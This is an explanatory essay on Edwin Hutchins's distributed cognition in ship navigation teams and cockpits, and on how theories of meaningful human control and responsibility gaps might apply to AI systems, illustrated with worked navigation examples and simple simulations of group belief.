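# Distributed cognition in ship navigation and cockpits as a model for understanding AI systems

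## What is distributed cognition, and why does it bear on responsibility for AI?

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies people and their tools as one system that processes information. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist by training, developed it in the 1980s and 1990s, first on the navigation bridges of US Navy ships and then in airliner cockpits. Other researchers have since applied it to scientific laboratories, computer interface design and AI systems.

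The standard example of distributed cognition is a ship coming into harbour. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) followed the crew of a Navy helicopter transport, the *Palau* (a pseudonym), as they brought it through San Diego harbour. Bazerman (1996), in his contribution to a *Review Symposium* on the book, describes how a team of up to ten people works out the ship's position about every three minutes. Some take bearings on landmarks, and others record the bearings and draw them on a chart. The ship gets in safely because these positions keep coming out right, but nobody on board computes them alone. The plotter, for example, works from numbers that somebody else has read out. Senior members of the team may well know everyone's job, but no one person knows everything that is going on at any moment.

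Hutchins argued that the team, with its instruments, worked out where the ship was, and he meant this literally, as a claim in cognitive science.

### Hutchins's proposal

Hutchins came to the subject by accident. In November 1980 he was aboard a Navy ship to study the people who ran its steam engines, and he went up to the bridge for the last hours of the voyage, partly to get some air. He logged all 61 engine and helm commands of the final 75 minutes, but the navigation team held his attention. When he began to study navigation in earnest in 1984, he still meant to find out how individuals think outside the laboratory. He saw how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over a group only after his first period at sea.

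Cognitive scientists explain what a person does by asking how the person represents information, and how those representations change, combine and move between parts of the mind. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins argued that one can ask almost the same questions about a larger system, such as a cockpit with two pilots and their instruments. The glossary *Some simple definitions in Distributed Cognition (DCog)* gives his definition of computation as "the propagation of representational state across representational media", which does not require the media to be inside a head.

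The change makes cognition easier to observe. A psychologist has to infer what is inside a person from carefully arranged experiments, but a researcher in a cockpit can see or hear many of the representations directly, because they are printed on cards, set on dials or spoken aloud. Hutchins could therefore say a lot about how such a system works while leaving open what happens inside each pilot.

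### Representation and unit of analysis

A representation is anything that someone uses to stand for something else, such as a bearing in a log, a pencil line on a chart, or a memory. The unit of analysis is the person or system whose information processing a study describes, such as one pilot or the whole cockpit. Long multiplication, such as 343 times 822, shows how the two ideas work together. The example comes from *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, a 1986 chapter by David Rumelhart and colleagues.

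Few people can see the answer to 343 times 822 just by looking at it. Someone with a pencil can write 822 under 343, multiply 2 by 3, and put a 6 in the right-hand column below. They continue in the same way, only ever multiplying one digit by another, and get rows of 686, 686 and 2744, each written one place further left than the row above. Adding up the columns gives 281,946.

Every numeral on the page is a representation, and so is its position, since the second 686 stands for 6,860 only because of where it is written. The page also stores the first row, so the person doesn't have to remember it while working on the second.

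The abilities that need explaining in written multiplication depend on the unit of analysis. If the unit is the person alone, the abilities are recalling small products, carrying digits and keeping columns straight. If it is the person with pencil and paper, the ability is multiplying three-digit numbers, which most people cannot do without the paper. Both descriptions are correct, but Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to credit the person with what the larger system does. Some people can do such multiplication in their heads, but Rumelhart and colleagues argue that they mostly do it by imagining the written version, an ability they first acquired by writing.

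Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, list three ways in which a cognitive process can spread: across the members of a group, between people's minds and their surroundings, and through time, so that earlier work changes the nature of later work. Long multiplication on paper already involves the last two, because whoever devised the written layout did part of the work centuries ago. Navigation on a ship's bridge involves all three, because several people share the work.

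Distributed cognition is a weaker claim than it may seem. Brown, in *Science as socially distributed cognition*, separates a cautious reading, on which it is useful to treat some group activities as cognitive while agency stays with individuals, from a radical one, on which human cognition is fundamentally a cultural and social process. He thinks Hutchins's own statements favour the radical reading. But Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, also wrote that distributed cognition is a way of looking at all cognition and makes no empirical claims, so no experiment could prove or disprove it. The empirical content comes from studies that trace particular representations from one place to the next. Describing an AI system and its users as a case of distributed cognition therefore reveals nothing new about them until someone traces the representations involved.

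In the multiplication example, a schoolchild can get 281,946 without knowing why the second row moves to the left. The system of child and paper gives the right answer even if nobody in the room understands why it is right. This lack of understanding hardly matters for homework, but it does for a weapon, a car or a medical diagnosis, because judgements of responsibility depend heavily on what people understood.

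### Why understanding matters to responsibility

Philosophers commonly tie a person's responsibility for an action to their control over it. In an influential account of that control, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) set out two conditions for what they called guidance control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) summarise and build on these conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

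Fischer and Ravizza require that the process leading to the action be moderately responsive to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it must enable the person to recognise a strong reason to act or hold back, and to act accordingly. Someone with agoraphobia fails this condition if she sees that a stranger in the street needs help and agrees that she ought to go out, but cannot. They also require that the process be the agent's own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it. To do so, she must believe, on suitable evidence, that her decisions have effects in the world and that others may judge her for those effects. A person who decides an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition and cannot afterwards blame the coin, but a victim of brainwashing does not meet it.

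A person can fail these tests when they act and still be responsible. The usual example is a drunk driver who causes a serious accident. He is too incapacitated at the wheel to pass the tests, but he chose to drink knowing that he would drive, and his responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. By the same reasoning, he would not be responsible if somebody had secretly drugged his tea.

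Fischer and Ravizza described how a single mind works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account that covers machines, and they cite an idea close to Hutchins's, the "extended mind". This is Andy Clark and David Chalmers's view that a mind can include things outside the body. They reason that if an autonomous system is part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, conditions on that mechanism can apply to the system too. They arrive at two necessary conditions for a system to be under "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. The tracing condition concerns what people understand.

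In the wording that closes their discussion of tracing, a system's "actions/states should be traceable to a proper moral understanding" held by "one or more relevant human persons who design or interact with the system". They spell this out as a demand for at least one human agent "in the design history or use context" who meets two requirements:

- (a) the person "understands or is in the position to understand the capabilities of the system", together with the effects that its use may have in the world;
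- (b) the person likewise understands, or could, that "others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them", given what the system does and "the role they occupy".

A few pages later, the condition is restated to require that the same person have both technical and moral understanding at the same time. People disagree about whether one person needs to have all of this understanding.

As worded, the condition requires someone who is in a position to understand, but it does not require anyone to follow every step as it happens. An experienced navigator who knows every job on the bridge could meet it without reading any of the bearings, so spreading a computation over ten people does not in itself violate it. The condition is also only a necessary one, so meeting it does not show that a system is safe or that its purpose is good.

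Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their examples from aviation. Airliners carry collision avoidance systems, and in a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to them, although he can override them. A pilot who could have checked beforehand whether the equipment would let him do his duty, and did not, may be responsible for a collision even if he could not prevent it in the moment. But his checks rely on the work of engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed and the pilot could not have known, responsibility may lie with that person instead, or with designers who did not properly understand what they had built. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask a different question from Hutchins, but they consider nearly the same people and equipment: pilots, navigation systems and designers.

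This borrowing has a difficulty, however. As Hutchins points out, theories of the extended mind start from an organism at the centre and describe how far its mind reaches. Distributed cognition assumes no centre, and some of the systems it covers have several or none. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own makes sense for one person with a notebook or a machine, but it is much less clear whose mechanism it is when the system is ten people and a chart table.

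Placing a person in the process is also not enough to establish responsibility. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) considers a person who must accept or reject a system's recommendations but gets too little information to judge whether they are correct. She has a kind of control but may not know when to intervene, and without that knowledge it is not appropriate to hold her responsible for intervening or failing to.

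### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean several things, and a crew or a company might be responsible in one sense but not another. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four senses.

Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it rests on intention, knowledge or control. An automated driving system can be involved in an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. The driver contributes to such a crash, as do the car maker, the firms that supplied the software and the machine learning, the other drivers whose data went into the system, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. Any of them may have a good excuse.

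Moral accountability is the duty, in some circumstances, to explain one's reasons and actions to others. A doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient the reasons for it fails to meet this duty, even if the diagnosis is right and nobody is to blame.

Public accountability is the duty of public agents to answer to a public forum, which can question them and pass judgement. It weakens when a government agency bases decisions on software from a private contractor, because discretion moves from officials citizens can confront to programmers and data analysts whose work is harder to scrutinise.

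Active responsibility is the duty to promote and achieve a society's shared goals and values, which includes preventing harm. It concerns what people should do in the future, unlike the other three kinds of responsibility, which concern past actions. Engineers or managers who attend only to the technical benefits of an AI product fail in this duty, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Different kinds of responsibility require different kinds of understanding. To be culpable, a person must have known something or been able to foresee it. When an explanation is required, several people might provide it together, each accounting for a part. Active responsibility can oblige people to acquire an understanding they do not yet have. So whether a group is responsible when each member understands only a part may depend on which kind of responsibility is meant.

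Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also insist that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability long before machine learning did. AI adds opacity and unpredictability to this older difficulty, known as the problem of many hands. This is a good reason to begin with ships and cockpits. On the *Palau*, many people share the work, but the instruments are not opaque and the procedures are written down, so one can see how much of the trouble comes from dividing the work itself.

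### Explaining and answering for AI systems

Researchers already use Hutchins's work to think about AI. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) uses his ship and cockpit studies as a framework for teams that run remote operations with AI support. *Channels and Substrates* (2026) uses them to argue against treating an AI as an independent agent added to people's work, and proposes building its intelligence into the instruments and surroundings that people already use. Both papers are about how such systems work, or could work better. The first question is whether distributed cognition does explain how AI systems work when we count the people who build, check and operate them as parts of the system.

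The second question is about distributed understanding, in which different people each understand part of how a system works and nobody understands the whole. Such understanding may help explain how an outcome came about. Can it also be part of what makes a particular person responsible for what the AI system did?

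## How does a navigation team work out where its ship is?

In the summer of 1984, Hutchins was a civilian psychologist at the Navy Personnel Research and Development Center in San Diego, where two successful projects had won him the freedom to choose his own topic. The job gave him access to ships, so he could study navigation at sea, and he had already navigated racing yachts. By his account, he talked his way aboard a ship and based himself on its navigation bridge.

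The *Palau* was one of several ships in the research. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins (1989) describe observing lone navigators and whole teams during real navigation rather than in simulators. They took notes throughout, made long audio recordings aboard two ships, and recorded sound and video aboard another. Hutchins transcribed all the conversations in *Cognition in the Wild* from recordings.

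A contributor to *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a thread on the gCaptain mariners' forum, had watched this work on Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987 and thought Hutchins explained it clearly and correctly.

### The team

Hutchins (1993) explains in *Learning to navigate* that somebody, usually working alone, keeps a plot of the ship's past and projected movements day and night whenever the ship is neither tied to a pier nor at anchor. On a long passage this work can go on for weeks or months. When the ship enters or leaves port, or has little room to manoeuvre for some other reason, there may be more to compute than one person can manage. The Navy then brings in a larger team, an arrangement it calls Sea and Anchor Detail.

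Two bearing takers stand on opposite sides of the ship and measure the directions of landmarks. A recorder writes down what they report, and a plotter draws it on the chart. Another team member measures the water's depth. The navigator and an assistant supervise. The results go to the conning officer, who directs the ship's movements and is responsible for them. According to the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, which summarises the case, the team works in four connected areas: the charthouse, the pilothouse, and a sighting position on each side of the ship.

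A fix is a position that the team has worked out. The team takes a fix every three minutes, and at 10 knots a ship covers about 1,000 yards in that time, so in a narrow channel a fix soon stops being useful.

### The fix cycle

A bearing is the direction from the ship to a landmark, measured in degrees clockwise from north, so east is 090°. A navigator who knows a landmark's bearing can draw a line through the landmark on the chart in that direction. The ship must be somewhere on this line, which navigators call a line of position. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross.

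In an invented example, a ship lies at the point (0, 0) on a grid marked in yards. A lighthouse stands due north at (0, 4000), a water tower north-east at (3000, 3000), and a chimney due east at (4000, 0). Their true bearings from the ship are 000°, 045° and 090°. The chart shows where the landmarks are, but the team has to work out where the ship is.

The cycle begins when a member of the team announces over the phone circuit that it is time to take bearings. Each bearing taker looks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a bearing scale, lines it up with a landmark and reads the direction as three digits, such as 045 for a water tower. The scale gets its reference direction from the ship's gyrocompass. When that compass once failed in a narrow channel, the crew had to reorganise the whole computation. Bazerman points out that taking a bearing involves some mental work, but not much.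 The bearing taker must match the name or description of a landmark to something visible on shore, read the scale at the right moment, and report without talking over anybody else, but doesn't need to know where the landmark is on the chart.

Timing matters because the ship keeps moving. At 10 knots it covers about five and a half yards a second, so someone who reads the scale ten seconds late takes the bearing from about 55 yards further on. With two bearing takers and three landmarks, one person has to take two bearings, so the three readings can't all be simultaneous.

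The recorder then hears the digits over the phone circuit, writes them in a log and repeats them aloud for the plotter. The recorder has to hear three digits correctly and enter them against the right landmark, but doesn't have to picture where 045° points. Unlike the spoken digits, the log stays on the table, where the plotter can look a number up again and a supervisor can check it. The U.S. Navy's *Navigation Workbook and Standard Bearing Book* (1973) confirms that all the Navy's ships were then using one standard bearing book for this record.

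At the chart table, the plotter turns the digits back into a direction with a hoey, a protractor with a movable arm. *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* (Hutchins, 2010) describes the steps. The plotter sets the arm to 45 degrees, then lays the hoey on the chart so that the arm passes through the water tower's symbol and the base of the scale lines up with the chart's directions. The plotter then draws a pencil line along the arm, but only near the ship's expected position. After doing the same for the other two landmarks, the plotter has three short lines, which in this example all cross at (0, 0).

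This step takes far more knowledge than the earlier ones. The plotter has to know the symbols on the chart, how to handle the hoey, and what a bearing means as a direction in space. Hutchins adds that a few crossing pencil lines are only a position to someone who has learned to see the chart as a picture of the water around the ship. (Whether the plotter, or anyone else on board, then knows where the ship is turns out to be a harder question.)

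Finally, the plotter projects the ship's course and speed forward to estimate where it will be at the next fix. This estimate determines where on the chart the plotter will draw the new lines, so each fix uses the results of the one before.

The team has other evidence of the ship's position besides the three bearings. While the plotter is drawing, another member measures and records the depth of the water, and from time to time the team compares the visual fixes with positions from radar and other devices. The contributor to the gCaptain thread adds that a second team elsewhere in the ship continuously plots radar positions. These positions serve as a comparison, and as a backup if visibility suddenly worsens and the bearing takers lose sight of the shore.

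### One misread bearing

Two lines are enough for a fix, but the team draws a third as a check. Suppose one of the bearing takers misreads the scale and reports the water tower at 047° instead of 045°. The number looks plausible, so the recorder writes it down and the plotter draws a line through the tower at 047°.

If the team had used only the lighthouse and the tower, the two lines would cross at about (0, 202). The plotter would mark the ship 202 yards north of its true position and have no reason to doubt it, because two lines that are not parallel always cross somewhere.

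The line from the chimney reveals the error. It still crosses the lighthouse line at (0, 0), but the line from the tower now misses that point. The tower line runs only 3,000 ÷ tan 47°, or about 2,798 yards, south in its first 3,000 yards west, so it crosses the lighthouse line 202 yards north of the ship. It runs 3,000 × tan 47°, or about 3,217 yards, west in its first 3,000 yards south, so it crosses the chimney line 217 yards west of the ship. The three lines now form a right-angled triangle with short sides of 202 and 217 yards.

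Real bearings are never perfect, so the three lines plotted from them nearly always form a triangle. A small triangle suggests that the information is good, and Hutchins says that navigators trust a fix less the larger its triangle is. In a harbour, a triangle with 200-yard sides means that something went wrong between sighting the landmarks and plotting the bearings on the chart.

The triangle does not reveal who made the mistake, however. Its corners correspond to three different explanations:

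- The ship is at (0, 0), and somebody read the tower as 047° when its bearing was 045°.
- The ship is at the western corner, where the lighthouse would bear 003°, and somebody read it as 000°.
- The ship is at the northern corner, where the chimney would bear 093°, and somebody read it as 090°.

The digits in the log would be the same under all three explanations, and the pencil lines would be the same to within a few yards. To choose between the explanations, the plotter needs more evidence, such as a second reading of each landmark, the depth of the water, or the position projected from the last round.

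The check can also fail completely. Suppose the other bearing taker mistakenly reports the chimney at 093° in the same cycle. The three lines now cross within about ten yards of each other, and the plotter gets a small triangle about 200 yards from the ship's actual position. A third line therefore protects the team well against one person's mistake, but much less well against several errors that agree.

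### The three-minute rule

To project the ship's next position, the plotter needs its speed. Because the fixes are three minutes apart, the plotter can divide the distance in yards between two successive fixes by 100 to get the speed in knots, or nautical miles per hour. A ship that has covered 1,500 yards between fixes is doing 15 knots.

The rule works because of a coincidence between units. Three minutes is one-twentieth of an hour. A nautical mile is very nearly 2,000 yards, so 100 yards is one-twentieth of a nautical mile. If the ship covers *d* yards in three minutes, then:

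speed in knots = (*d* ÷ 2,000) ÷ (3 ÷ 60) = (*d* ÷ 2,000) × 20 = *d* ÷ 100

A nautical mile is in fact about 2,025 yards, so the rule gives a speed just over one per cent too high. A calculated speed of 15 knots is really about 14.8 knots, a difference that hardly matters over three minutes. The plotter can also use the rule in reverse to predict the next fix, which at 10 knots should lie about 1,000 yards further along the course.

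In practice the plotter finds the speed without dividing. As Hutchins describes it, the plotter sets the two points of a pair of dividers on the two fixes, carries the dividers to the chart's yard scale without changing the gap, and puts one point on zero. The other point lands on the mark for 1500, and the plotter ignores the last two zeros and reads 15. The same gap represents first a distance and then a speed, and only the plotter's reading of it changes.

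In a 1990 chapter on team navigation, Hutchins compared this with other ways of calculating speed. A ship's captain who blogs about seamanship quotes the chapter at length in Kennebec Captain's *Nautical Slide Rule* (2009). With pencil and paper or a calculator, you have to remember that speed is distance divided by time, convert yards to miles and minutes to hours, and then divide. Hutchins found that this takes many tens of steps, counting every key press or written symbol as one. A tired person using a calculator can also multiply distance by time by mistake, which a nautical slide rule prevents because its scales allow only the correct relation between the three quantities. The captain likes to use one when arriving on the bridge at three in the morning.

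Hutchins concluded that such tools replace a hard task with an easier one, such as reading a number off a scale, rather than making the person cleverer. I find this convincing for the three-minute rule, because people did most of the reasoning long before the ship sailed, when they chose the units and the interval. But the shortcut only works under the conditions it was made for. A plotter who applied it to fixes two minutes apart would get 10 knots for a ship doing 15, and someone who had learned the rule without the reason for it might not see why.

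Hutchins later decided that his original account of the rule had left out the navigator's body. In the 2010 chapter he suggests that an experienced plotter may feel in the hand that the dividers are unusually far apart, and so realise the distance is odd before reading any number. He calls the chapter's argument speculative, but if he is right about this, the feel of the dividers is one more check.

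### How the team catches its mistakes

Seifert and Hutchins were surprised by how many errors the teams made. The teams found and corrected virtually all of them, so anyone who saw only the finished positions would not have guessed how many there had been.

They argue that a ship can never eliminate error, because people have to learn these jobs by doing them. Experienced sailors leave and novices replace them. A school can teach the separate skills, but novices mostly have to learn to work together on the bridge. So while the team is finding the ship's position, it always has to train the people who will find it next year.

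To catch somebody else's error, you have to be able to see or hear it, know enough to recognise it as an error, and be paying attention. On these ships the first two conditions usually go together because of the order in which people learn the jobs. A novice starts with the simplest work, gathering readings, and moves on to jobs that process what others have gathered. Sailors therefore move through the team in the same direction as the information. A plotter who receives a doubtful bearing has probably taken hundreds of bearings and knows how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins say that a team doesn't have to work like this, and that apparently nobody planned it.

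It also means that the team members' understanding overlaps. A senior member understands their own job and most of the jobs below it, while a novice may understand only one. This makes the *Palau* a fairly mild case of distributed understanding. A project in which engineers, lawyers and operators each learn only their own trade would not have the same overlap.

One incident shows how useful the overlap can be. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour entrance, somebody asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. A more experienced quartermaster (the Navy's term for a navigation specialist) was watching and objected that the ship could not go that far west and still be back by 1600.

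Suppose the ship was one hour's sailing from the harbour. It would reach the novice's mark at 1500 and get home at 1900, three hours late. The right method is to start with the four hours available, subtract the one hour needed to return from the ship's present position, and halve the remaining three. The ship can go west for another hour and a half, then turn round and take two and a half hours to get back. The novice had used a familiar method for a different problem, finding how far the ship is from some place. A more experienced colleague who recognises this can explain what is missing, which helps the novice more than being told that the answer is wrong.

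A team member's horizon of observation is the part of the others' work that they can see and hear. On the bridge it is often wide. The recorder repeats the bearings aloud, the plotter draws on a chart that others can look at, and many errors are caught because somebody nearby notices them. Seifert and Hutchins observed that members seem to feel responsible for any part of the work they can help with, not just their own jobs. A wide horizon also lets novices learn from corrections meant for other people, but the more of the work people can hear, the more there is to distract them from their own.

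Access and knowledge are sometimes not enough, because people doing different jobs think about the same number differently. The bearing takers know what the bearings are for, but Seifert and Hutchins found that they often behaved like "meter readers", reporting the digits without thinking about the direction they represent. In the invented example, someone who read the water tower as 245° would place it on nearly the opposite side of the ship. A bearing taker thinking about directions would notice the error at once, but a meter reader might pass it on for the plotter to find.

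The remedy Seifert and Hutchins suggest is to show the bearing takers the full circle of the compass instead of the small part of the scale that they normally see. But they warn that people who know roughly what the answer should be may start to see that answer on the scale. The full view also wouldn't help with the error in the example, because 047° is just as plausible as 045°, and the team can catch that error only by checking the bearing against the other two lines.

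Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the computing but watches how the others do it and checks whether the result matches the ship's surroundings. Seifert and Hutchins compare this role to that of a ship's captain or the senior captain in an airliner. The drawbacks are that the evaluator could otherwise do some of the work, perhaps with fewer mistakes than a novice, and may notice an error later than someone involved in the computation would.

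In the 1990 chapter, as quoted in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, Hutchins wrote that the spread of knowledge across the team makes it "very robust in the face of individual component failure". The observations support this for ordinary slips, but all the teams he and Seifert studied were working satisfactorily, so we don't know from this work how often such a team fails. A team can fail when the workload rises, because people then make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for catching each other's.

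## Can a team have abilities and biases that its members lack?

The workload on the *Palau*'s bridge rose suddenly when the gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering harbour. The bearing takers could still see their landmarks, but they could no longer read true bearings off a scale. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) argued that the team arrived at a good new division of labour before any of its members knew what it was. He also simulated groups on a computer and found that the way members communicate can change what a group concludes. Both results support his general claim in *Cognition in the Wild* that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing the individuals in them.

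### Finding a bearing without the gyrocompass

Without the gyrocompass to show true north, a bearing taker could measure only a relative bearing, the angle clockwise from the ship's bow to the landmark. To turn this into a true bearing, the team also needed the magnetic compass to find out which way the bow was pointing.

A magnetic compass has two errors. The ship's own magnetism pulls the needle aside by an amount called the deviation, which changes as the ship turns. The needle also points to magnetic north rather than true north, and the angle between the two, called the variation, depends on where in the world the ship is. Navigators count each error as positive if it is to the east and negative if it is to the west. The team therefore had to work out:

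true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

In the earlier invented example, the water tower's true bearing was 045°. Suppose the compass now reads 327°, the deviation is 2° east, the variation is 14° east, and the bearing taker sees the tower 62° clockwise from the bow. The sum is 327° + 2° + 14° + 62° = 405°. A full circle is 360°, so the true bearing is 405° − 360°, or 045°.

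Each bearing takes three additions, so a fix from three landmarks takes nine. But the first three terms are the same for every landmark as long as the ship holds its heading. One person can add them once to get a true heading of 343°, and the team then has to add only the relative bearings: 17° for the lighthouse, 62° for the tower and 107° for the chimney. This takes five additions, which two people can share. Everyone on the bridge also understands 343° as a direction and can compare it with the course the ship is supposed to be steering, whereas starting by adding the variation to the tower's relative bearing would give 76°, which isn't a meaningful direction.

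However, the shortcut makes some mistakes harder to notice. If the person working out the heading forgets the deviation, all three bearings come out 2° too low. The lines then form a triangle with short sides of about 70 yards, and the whole triangle lies roughly 150 yards or more south-east of the ship. When one bearing taker misread only the tower by 2°, the short sides were over 200 yards. The team would have less reason to suspect the shared error because its triangle is smaller, even though the error affects every line on the chart.

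The timing also becomes harder, because the heading and the relative bearing both change when the ship turns and so must be read at the same moment. If the ship is turning at half a degree a second, reading the compass four seconds late adds another 2° of error. While the gyrocompass worked, the sight's scale corrected for the ship's turning automatically.

### How the team found its new arrangement

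Hutchins describes a rather chaotic search before the crew settled into a stable and efficient way of working. Looking back, he thought it was just the sort of solution one would hope a designer would produce. Some parts of it did come from conscious reflection, but he argues that the new division of mental work came instead from individuals adjusting what they were doing to meet what they saw as local demands.

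It is easy to imagine how this might happen. Suppose that the plotter is doing every sum from the beginning and falling behind. The recorder has the next relative bearing ready, is tired of waiting, and asks for the ship's heading in order to start adding. The plotter works it out and calls "343". When the next relative bearing comes in, the recorder still has 343 written down and uses it again. The recorder wanted to stop waiting, and the plotter wanted to get back to the chart. Neither of them meant to split the calculation at the true heading, but they have now done so, and they are saving four additions per fix. (This sequence is invented, and the *Palau*'s crew may have got there differently.)

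Hutchins concluded that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself before it was discovered by any of the participants", though the participants may have learned it once it existed. If he is right, the crew for a time divided the work in a way that nobody on the bridge had decided on.

His evidence is a close study of recordings of what the team did and said. Recordings are good evidence of who supplied which number and when, but weaker evidence of what people were thinking. A plotter might see a better method and start using it without telling anyone. The new arrangement would then seem unplanned, even though one person had planned it.

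Hutchins later criticized his account of the three-minute rule for leaving out the navigator's body, and in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* he accepted that this criticism applied to all of *Cognition in the Wild*. He also went back to his video records to study how the team adapts to disturbances. In *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*, he describes his hypothesis that the team is robust partly because of how its members use their bodies. For example, a recorder who sees the plotter hesitate over a sum might step in without being asked, and a transcript of their speech would not show why. Team members may therefore have understood more about each other's difficulties than their words suggest, though much less than how the whole system works.

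The gyrocompass failure was also a single incident that ended well. It can show that a team may reorganise itself without a plan, but not how often teams in similar trouble settle on a bad arrangement or fail to find any.

### How a simulated mind settles on an interpretation

A computer simulation lets researchers compare the same group under different rules about who talks to whom, which they can't do with the real crew bringing the *Palau* into harbour. Hutchins published such a simulation in a 1991 chapter, *The Social Organization of Distributed Cognition*, and discussed it again in *Cognition in the Wild*. He started from the communication he had observed in the navigation team, formed some simple hypotheses about how such communication affects a group, and explored them with communities of connectionist networks.

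A connectionist network consists of simple units with links between them. In a network that interprets a situation, each unit can stand for a possible belief, and its activation represents how strongly the simulated person holds that belief. Links are positive between beliefs that fit together, so activating one strengthens the other, and negative between beliefs that conflict. Evidence from outside activates some of the units, and the program then updates all of them repeatedly until they stop changing. By then, one consistent set of beliefs is usually active and its rivals are not, and this set is the network's interpretation.

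Two networks can interpret the same situation differently. Hutchins says that, without communication, the interpretation a network reaches depends on how the links constrain the beliefs, what evidence the network receives, and which units are active at the start. Each network also shows confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Once a set of beliefs is active, the beliefs keep each other active, and new evidence has to be strong enough to overcome that mutual support.

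Hutchins joined these networks into a community, so that the state of one could influence the state of another. He could then change which networks communicated and how strongly they influenced each other, without changing anything inside any network.

### How talking changes what a group concludes

A much simpler invented model shows why this matters. Three sailors see a shape in the haze and must decide whether it is the water tower or an oil tank further along the shore. Each sailor's opinion is a number from +1 (certain it is the tower) to −1 (certain it is the tank). Each round multiplies every sailor's opinion by 1.5, because beliefs reinforce themselves. If the sailors are talking, each also adds 0.4 times the average opinion of the other two. Opinions can't go above +1 or below −1.

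The first sailor starts at +0.4, leaning towards the tower, and the other two start at −0.1.

| Round | Silent: first sailor | Silent: each of the others | Talking: first sailor | Talking: each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| 1 | +0.60 | −0.15 | +0.56 | −0.09 |
| 2 | +0.90 | −0.23 | +0.80 | −0.04 |
| 3 | +1.00 | −0.34 | +1.00 | +0.09 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −0.51 | +1.00 | +0.35 |
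| 5 | +1.00 | −0.76 | +1.00 | +0.80 |
| 6 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

If the sailors stay silent, they end up two to one in favour of the tank. If they talk from the start, all three become certain that it is the tower, even though they have the same first impressions and see nothing new in either case. If they start talking only after round 6 of the silent version, nobody changes their mind. The first sailor is too certain for the others to sway, and each of the others hears one opinion for the tank and one for the tower, which cancel out.

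Now suppose that the haze thins and each sailor gets evidence for the tank, worth −0.6 in every round. A lone sailor who is certain of the tower drops to 0.9, then 0.75, and favors the tank by the fifth round. In the group that has reached agreement by talking, each sailor's new opinion is 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.3, which the limit reduces to 1, so no one's opinion changes. Evidence has to be stronger than 0.5 to change a lone sailor's mind, but stronger than 0.9 to change anyone's in the group. The sailors keep treating each other's agreement as fresh support for the tower, although the other two only came to believe in the tower by talking.

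Hutchins got a similar effect from his networks. He restarted the community repeatedly, making communication more persuasive each time. The networks moved more quickly towards an interpretation, some to one and some to the other, and then responded only a little to further evidence. He thought a community with extremely rich communication would be more prone to confirmation bias than any individual mind.

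Hutchins thought that people could "perhaps" communicate richly enough for this to happen to them. He cited a 1982 study by Buckhout, in which groups whose members had all witnessed a crime put together joint descriptions of the suspect. These were more complete than the individual reports but contained significantly more incorrect and stereotyped details. The study supports the idea that discussion can introduce errors, but it doesn't show that the groups would have resisted correction, which is the more worrying part of the simulation.

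### Giving one member the decision

Groups often avoid endless disagreement by letting one person decide, particularly when time is short. In the first of two versions of this that Hutchins modelled, every network forms an interpretation, but the one with authority receives nothing from the others. The group may consider more possibilities than one person would, but this doesn't affect the decision, which is still one individual's. Hutchins thought this could also happen by accident, and cited a ship collision in which someone in the group had the right interpretation but it never reached the person in charge.

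In the second version, the authority network receives input from all the other networks, which receive none from each other. It then follows the balance of their interpretations, and can switch its own if their input has enough weight. The same is true of the three sailors if the first has authority and hears the other two, who no longer listen to anybody. If their opinions count for 0.4, as before, the first sailor still becomes certain of the tower. If they count for 0.9, the first sailor leans more and more towards the tower for four rounds, then wavers, and switches to the tank in the seventh.

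In this arrangement, advisers cannot talk each other into a shared mistake before the authority hears from them. But they may still be wrong, and an authority who follows them closely will then be wrong too. Hutchins's simulation gives a reason to keep some opinions independent for a while, especially when the evidence is ambiguous, but it does not show that any one way of organising a group is best.

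### How much the simulation can show

The strength of influence also matters in other models. *Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, reviews simulations by Glinton and colleagues (2010) in which a few agents receive readings from an unreliable sensor and the rest hear only from their neighbours. If agents give their neighbours' reports too little credibility, beliefs hardly spread. If they give them too much, a single neighbour can change an agent's mind, and large waves of agreement become frequent. At levels in between, most changes stay small, but occasionally one spreads through the whole network. In one example, nine readings convince a single agent, and a tenth sets off a chain of changes that convinces everybody.

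The network's shape also mattered. More credibility produced larger waves in every type of network that Glinton and colleagues tried, but the effect was weaker in hierarchical ones. Knowing how each agent weighs evidence is therefore not enough to predict how far a belief will spread.

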